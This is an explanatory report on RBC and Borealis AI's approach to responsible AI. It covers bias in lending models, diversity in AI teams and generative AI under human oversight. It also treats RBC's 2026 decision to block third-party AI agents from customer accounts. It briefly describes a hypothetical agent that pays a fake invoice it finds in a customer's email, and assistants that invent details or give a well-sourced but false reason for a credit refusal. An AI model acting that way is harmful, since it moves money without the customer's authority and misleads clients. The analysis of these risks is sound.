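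Synthetic data also can't correct biased lending records, because a good generator reproduces the loan officers' bias and can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### Advice from a bank

Agrafioti also wrote an opinion piece for the Globe and Mail, a national newspaper, with Alex LaPlante, then a director at Borealis AI. The piece cites the survey, so it must date from after the September 2020 poll. An undated RBC summary of the piece quotes Agrafioti and LaPlante's concern that the public thinks businesses "are not upholding their core responsibilities of accountability and transparency".

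In RBC's account, they wanted Canada to lead in ethical AI and named its banks and financial regulators as natural "early adopters", because the sector has long had rules for using AI safely. They proposed four steps:

- Regulated industries such as finance and health care should share what they know about developing AI responsibly.
- Companies should audit their AI for bias at every stage of development as well as on launch day.
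- The industry should bring in more diverse people and make sure its data represent the population.
- The public should learn about the benefits and risks of AI, so that people can ask tougher questions of their leaders.

The second step is the most practical because a team can easily drop a proxy it finds while choosing its data. If it finds the proxy after launch, it may have to rebuild the model and reconsider past decisions. LaPlante said much the same to members of Parliament on 24 March 2022, when she recommended "ethics by design" from the first data collection to the monitoring of the finished system (openparliament.ca, 2022). She was still arguing for it in March 2026 in a podcast interview with Gupta, *Responsible AI by Design* (Gupta, 2026).

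An essay for the hub by RBC Borealis describes two sources of bias besides the training data. Engineers can introduce bias through design choices, such as tuning a speech system to English accents at the expense of other languages. People can also use even an unbiased model unfairly.

Hermes Investment, an investor that had discussed AI oversight with the bank, called the hub's five areas, together with RBC's published principles and oversight, emerging best practice specifically in disclosing ethical AI principles.

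### Diversity in AI teams

On 6 July 2022, Agrafioti expanded on the third step in a BetaKit article, *It's never been more important to address diversity in AI*. She argued that whether a model is inclusive can depend on who is on the team, whom they consult and what they value. Fairness tests and monitoring help, she wrote, but organizations must "focus as much on people as they do on science". She argued that a varied team is better at challenging assumptions and noticing gaps in data. Her definition of variety included age, ability, work experience, social background and experience of discrimination, as well as gender and race.

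She cited figures showing that women accounted for only 15 per cent of published AI research and 19.9 per cent of new computer science doctorates, while Black graduates received an average of 3.1 per cent of the doctorates. Her main remedy was Let's Solve It, a Borealis mentorship programme in which undergraduates from diverse backgrounds use AI on real problems. Some of them had since found internships or jobs in AI, though she didn't say how many. The article ends with a link to RBC's job openings, so it also served as recruitment.

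Her figures show that the field is unrepresentative, but she didn't compare models from different teams to test whether more varied teams build fairer ones. More varied teams could still plausibly catch some kinds of mistake. In the earlier example of a biased lender, a colleague who grew up in the east of the city might ask why the model gives lower scores to eastern addresses.

In October 2023 Agrafioti was honorary chair for Canada of Women in AI, a network that promotes women in the field. Asked how to improve representation, she said "all we have to do is get out of their way", according to Women in AI's *Dr. Foteini Agrafioti, Honorary Chair Canada* (2023). Her own programme provides mentors and training, which suggests that more is needed. She also told the interviewer that fairer teams start with educating young women.

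### Bank practice at a small firm

The first of the four steps assumes that bank methods will work elsewhere, but most of the businesses in RBC's polls were very different from RBC. Banks do have long experience with model governance, as a speaker in RBC Borealis' *Breaking Down Silos with Responsible AI* noted.

Independent validation is the hardest part to copy, because a firm with one data specialist has nobody else to check the model. Hiring a second specialist costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. If a check takes six weeks of a specialist's time, at $150,000 a year, it costs about $17,000. A bank that uses the model for 100,000 decisions a year pays about 17 cents per decision, while a retailer that uses it for 500 pays about $35. The retailer might reasonably decide to skip the check or not use the model at all.

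Some bank practices take few resources, though. Any firm can keep a list of the AI systems it uses, put a named person in charge of each, record complaints and errors, and decide in advance who may switch a system off. It can also focus on systems that could do real harm, as OSFI lets banks do. A tool that sorts invoices needs much less attention than one that screens job applicants.

Banks also have a supervisor that can make them carry out the expensive parts of responsible AI. In its essay, RBC Borealis acknowledges that responsible AI costs money and slows work down, and that businesses in unregulated settings could be free to take risks that "compromise society". A retailer can ignore the bank's guidance without facing an inspector. Sharing good practice helps firms that already want to follow it, but the 2022 poll suggests that many had other priorities.

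Small firms also probably buy most of their AI. The common uses in that poll included fraud detection, customer records and bookkeeping, all of which software companies sell ready-made. A buyer usually can't see the training data or change the model, so it can't follow Agrafioti and LaPlante's advice to audit for bias at every stage of development. The seller can, and it can spread the cost of an independent check over thousands of customers. Asking the seller for the results of such a check would be more realistic for most of the firms RBC polled, but none of the four steps mentions sellers.

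## 2023 to 2026: generative AI at RBC

In late 2023, Borealis AI paid for an article about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images on request. The article, Innovating Canada's *Generative AI*, also ran in a print supplement, *Future Of AI 2023* (2023), with the label "sponsored by Borealis AI". Neighbouring articles refer back to events in November 2023, so the supplement probably came out that December or soon after. Neither version has a named author, so the claims are best attributed to Borealis AI rather than to Agrafioti, who ran the institute at the time.

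The institute listed concerns about privacy, security, misinformation and client experience, and wrote that the technology "will only be implemented if all risks and concerns are addressed". "Addressed" must mean something like "reduced enough for this particular use", because in the same article the institute described productivity gains that banks could have immediately and told companies not to hesitate. Read literally, the condition would have kept generative AI out of RBC altogether, since language models sometimes produce false information and nobody knows how to rule that out.

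The article's working rule is that generative AI should help employees write code, search for information and summarize documents, under "strict human oversight", and that employees should then deal with the clients. A bank can follow this rule, unlike Agrafioti's earlier demand to exclude bias "beyond a doubt". But the rule relies heavily on employees noticing when the software is wrong.

### What Agrafioti put her name to

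In mid-November 2023, Agrafioti gave a keynote at an invitation-only forum on generative AI run by RBC and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. Brooks (2023), in *Industry leaders gather for CIFAR RBC Generative AI Leadership Forum*, reports that companies there discussed how to deploy the technology safely. Another sponsored article, this one under her name, appeared a year later. In *Unlocking Data Transforms Insights Into Impact*, Agrafioti (2024) tied the value of generative AI to the depth and strength of the data behind it, and described Lumina, RBC's internal system for collecting data in real time.

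In 2019 she had talked about customer data mainly as preserving old prejudices, whereas here she treats it as an asset. Both can be true of the same records, because a longer financial history helps a model predict what someone will do but also includes the effects of any loan they were wrongly denied.

She also helps teach a one-day AI course for senior executives and members of RBC's board. In *Responsible AI adoption and implementation*, an undated RBC Borealis article about the course, she said that staying ahead in AI "requires ongoing investment in our people". Training the board helps model governance, because directors who don't understand a model can't ask hard questions about it. The institute added that RBC envisions AI informing most client interactions and business decisions, a much larger ambition than anything she described in 2019.

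By then she led more than 600 people, partly because Borealis AI had merged with the bank's data platform and architecture teams to form RBC Borealis. An unsigned, undated first-person post on RBC Borealis' website announced the merger. Agrafioti may have written it. The post mentions RBC's third straight year in the top three of the Evident AI Index. Evident, a London benchmarking firm, first published that annual ranking in January 2023, so the merger probably happened around autumn 2024.

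The merger brought researchers closer to the engineers who turn their work into products. It may also have made independent validators harder to find.

RBC often cites the Evident ranking as proof of its strength in AI. In October 2026 it ranked third again, behind JPMorgan and Capital One. RBC counted this as the fifth straight year, while The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, counted three. Perhaps the bank was including years when it was in the top three but not third. Evident scores 50 banks on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency (Chouiekh, 2026, *TD cracks global top 10 for AI again*). A high score for talent or innovation does not show whether RBC's credit model treats applicants fairly.

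In January 2025, RBC partnered with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, to develop North for Banking, which Fintech.ca (2026) describes as a generative AI product for financial services. RBC's employees would still be partly responsible for catching the product's mistakes, so it matters whether the bank's earlier AI products are a good guide to this one.

### Why NOMI and Aiden are weak precedents

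Borealis AI gave two RBC products as examples of responsible AI. NOMI gives customers insights into their finances in the bank's app, and Aiden is an electronic trading platform. RBC Borealis says Agrafioti's leadership contributed to Aiden and NOMI Forecast. In RBC Borealis' *Foteini Agrafioti story behind Aiden*, she presents Aiden as a scientific milestone for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well.

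Trading suits this method because the score is easy to calculate. Suppose a client wants to sell 100,000 shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so a program spreads the sales over the day. If it gets an average of $49.98 a share when the day's average price was $50.00, the client receives $2,000 less than at the average price. The client can see that figure the same evening and switch to another firm.

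Borealis AI said Aiden had earned clients' trust through "explainable insights and transparency", but gave no survey or trading results to support this. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't carry over well to generative AI. A client can compare a trade with the market price, and a customer can compare a forecast of next week's bills with the actual bills, but neither has a similar way to check a paragraph of advice.

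RBC has since extended the Aiden name to tools that produce text. One of them, Aiden QuickTakes, helps draft investment research, which someone at the bank then has to read. The tool makes drafting up to 95 per cent faster, according to RBC's October 2026 release.

### One adviser's question

Many business AI assistants answer questions by searching the company's own documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Agentic AI* (2025), an episode of RBC's podcast, Adel El Hallak of the chipmaker Nvidia explained that the technique turns a company's documents into vectors (lists of numbers) that software can search by meaning.

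Suppose an adviser at a hypothetical bank asks whether a client can withdraw money from a one-year deposit after 60 days. The bank recently raised the waiting period from 30 days to 90, but both versions of the rule are still in its files.

1. **Retrieval.** The software has already cut the bank's documents into passages and given each a vector. It converts the question as well and looks for the closest match. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough here. The question is (0.80, 0.60), the old rule is (0.60, 0.80) and the new rule is (0.96, 0.28). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.96 for the old rule and 0.94 for the new one. The software picks the old rule, because it measures similarity of meaning and both passages are about the same thing.
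2. **Drafted answer.** The language model receives the question along with the old rule. It writes that the client can withdraw, since 60 days is past the 30-day minimum.
3. **Cited source.** The assistant adds a link to the passage it used.
4. **Human check.** The adviser follows the link and finds the 30-day minimum, just as the answer described it. She tells the client to go ahead, which is wrong.

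The adviser did what the bank asked and still missed the error. An assistant can fail in several other ways that require different checks.

| Failure | Example | How the adviser could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated passage | The 30-day rule | Check the date and look for a newer version |
| Missed exception | Another document has a separate rule for retirement accounts | Search for it herself |
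| Dropped condition | The answer omits that the client loses some interest | Read the whole passage |
| Invented detail | The answer includes a $50 fee that isn't in the passage | Compare each claim with the passage |
| Incomplete question | The adviser forgot to mention the type of account | Know the client's situation |

Following the link exposes a dropped condition or an invented fee, but not an exception in a document the software never retrieved. Some of these failures are easier to prevent than to catch. For instance, the bank could delete superseded rules from the files, which would have given this adviser the right answer.

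### Why a citation doesn't explain a credit decision

A citation lets the adviser check whether an answer is correct, but it doesn't show why the model wrote it. The model could have produced the same sentence from patterns in its training data and attached a suitable link. This hardly matters for the deposit question, because the correct answer is in the bank's rules and anyone who reads the current version can confirm it.

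The correct decision on a loan application can't be looked up in a document, and the reason for a refusal lies in how the credit model combined that applicant's details. If an adviser asked the assistant why a client was refused, it might retrieve the lending policy and write that the bank considers missed payments and existing debts. That would be accurate and the link would work, but the assistant would have no information about how the credit model assessed this application. The client might get a fluent, well-sourced explanation that differs from the bank's actual reasons.

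A bank could give the assistant the credit model's actual output, including Shapley values, and have it put that output into plain language. The explanation would then be only as reliable as those values, which can change from one run to the next.

### How much people catch

Human oversight gets harder as more people use a tool. When RBC set up its AI Group in February 2026, about 27,000 employees used RBC Assist, an in-house assistant, and 8,000 used Aiden, according to FStech's *RBC launches dedicated group to develop AI tools*. By October, the two tools had over 72,000 users in total. Most of these people presumably have no training in checking models, and they have other work to do.

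People can add something to an AI system, as the radiologists mentioned earlier did, but those radiologists were specialists examining scans for a known kind of problem. An adviser may not know what kind of mistake to look for, and she will probably check less often once the assistant has been right for a few weeks.

Advisers may check an assistant's answers less as they come to trust it, which can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers a day and 50 are wrong. Advisers check half of the answers and spot 80 per cent of the errors in those, so they catch 20 errors and the other 30 reach clients. The bank then installs a better model that makes only 40 errors. Advisers trust it more and check only one answer in five, so they catch about 6 errors and about 34 reach clients, slightly more than before.

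These figures are invented, but a bank that advertises strict human oversight ought to know the real ones. It could measure them by planting known errors in a sample of answers and counting how many of those errors advisers report. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays.

Analysts' time is the other constraint. RBC reports that its research analysts covered an average of 14.5 companies each in 2024 and more than 17.5 by October 2026, and that they are on track for 22. At 22, an analyst working the same hours would have about a third less time for each company than in 2024. That may be fine if drafting used to take up most of the day. But if RBC uses all the time saved on drafting to cover more companies, analysts will have none left for more careful checking.

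### From "exactly why" to "the factors"

In the interview with Rotman Insights Hub, Agrafioti said she wanted the bank to know exactly why a model made a lending decision. The principles currently on RBC's website cover privacy and security, accountability, fairness, and transparency. For transparency, RBC seeks to provide information so that people affected by an AI system "can understand the factors that led to a decision".

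That is a more modest promise in one way, because a list of factors can be accurate without explaining the outcome. For example, the earlier applicant's missed payment and high card balance cut her estimated chance of repaying from 0.90 to 0.74. This is below the invented lender's break-even point of 0.893, so the lender refuses her and names both factors. She pays down her card and applies again, but the missed payment alone leaves her at 0.86, and the lender refuses her again. Someone who knew exactly why the model had refused her could have told her that paying down the card wouldn't be enough.

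RBC's newer principle goes further in one respect, because it covers what the bank tells the people affected, while Agrafioti was describing what the bank has to know. The principle also applies to every AI system at the bank, so it was bound to be looser than a rule for loans alone. RBC may well hold its credit models to a stricter standard internally.

Those models have become harder to explain. ATOM, the foundation model behind RBC's retail lending, uses transactions from cards, accounts and rewards programmes to help decide how much credit to offer, according to Chouiekh (2026), in *RBC’s new AI chief says data will set winners apart*. A refusal could then depend on small contributions from hundreds of purchases, which are hard to turn into reasons a customer could use. Purchases can also act as proxies, because where people shop can reveal where they live, and sometimes their religion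 or ethnicity.

RBC states that it tests its systems for fairness and tries to keep improving them. Its principles don't specify a fairness measure, the groups it compares or any results, so customers have to trust the testing. According to RBC's October release, machine learning led to almost $300 million in additional credit limit increases for people with short credit histories. This is encouraging for newcomers to Canada, but it isn't a fairness test because it doesn't show whether equally reliable borrowers in different groups have the same chance of approval.

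### A new executive for AI

RBC created the AI Group in February 2026 and chose Bruce Ross, its head of technology for the previous 12 years, to run it. The group absorbed RBC Borealis and reports directly to McKay, the chief executive. According to RBC's profile of Ross, his duties include making sure the bank leads the market in "trust, controls and governance".

He also has a financial target. RBC expects AI to generate between $700 million and $1 billion in value by 2027, and Ross told Chouiekh that finance staff audit the gains before the bank publishes them. RBC's public principles, by contrast, contain no number for fairness. Giving one executive both jobs could help, since he has the authority to stop a risky project. But stopping one would count against his own target, which is a good reason to keep model validation outside his group, as OSFI's demand for independent review implies.

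Ross acknowledged in the same interview that many fears about AI are legitimate. He kept to the 2023 rule in at least one business, saying that wealth management clients will, for now, deal with a person and not directly with an AI agent. An AI agent uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps, so it can take wrong actions as well as write wrong statements.

### Agents in customers' accounts

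In October 2026, RBC had to decide how to handle third-party AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, that can act for a customer online, which could include logging in to a bank. Ross said RBC was concerned about agents accessing customers' accounts and moving money (Chouiekh, *RBC’s AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents*, 22 October 2026). He said the bank would block them unless there were sufficient safeguards. RBC needed to be able to prevent unauthorized activity and establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

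Less than a week later, RBC blocked personal AI agents. In a memo, two other executives, Naim Kazmi and Erica Nielsen, cited actions beyond what customers expect and exposure to legal liability as the reasons, according to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. A spokesperson confirmed on 28 October that the block stops third-party personal agents from directly accessing online banking and other RBC services that require a login. Bank of Montreal doesn't allow such agents either, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

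For example, a customer might ask an AI agent to pay her bills, and the agent might also pay a fake invoice it finds in her email. If the agent used her password, the payment could look to the bank as if she had made it herself. She authorized the agent but not this payment, and it isn't obvious whether she, the bank or the agent's maker should bear the loss. RBC can't validate the agent beforehand as it would its own model, because RBC has no access to the agent's model or its training data.

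A complete block is a blunt solution, however. Chouiekh notes that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, has urged financial institutions to verify agents' identities and restrict their access to sensitive information. El Hallak gave similar advice on RBC's podcast, comparing an agent to a new employee who should get access only to what the job requires. A bank could let an agent read balances but not move money, or require the customer to approve each payment on her phone.

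Such arrangements are difficult in Canada because it lacks comprehensive rules for open banking, which lets customers share their financial data securely with approved companies. Even the proposed rules cover access to data but not payments. Many financial apps get around this by logging in with the customer's password. Some big banks forbid this in their terms of service but have generally been reluctant to block it because so many customers use those apps. RBC was willing to be stricter with agents, which only a small portion of its clients use.

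The bank also has a commercial interest in the block, though this doesn't make the security concern less real. If customers do their banking through Muse, Meta gets the daily contact with them that RBC has now. RBC isn't opposed to agents in general. According to WatersTechnology's *Blue water rafting*, the job of RBC's AI Group includes researching new uses for agents, and the bank is building a governance layer to reduce their risks.

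McKay defended the decision on LinkedIn by writing that "trust will matter as much as capability" if AI is to spread through the economy. Agrafioti had been making much the same argument since 2019, but it is unclear whether she has said anything publicly about agents. She doesn't speak in the bank's podcast episode about them, and the warnings in October came from Ross and McKay.
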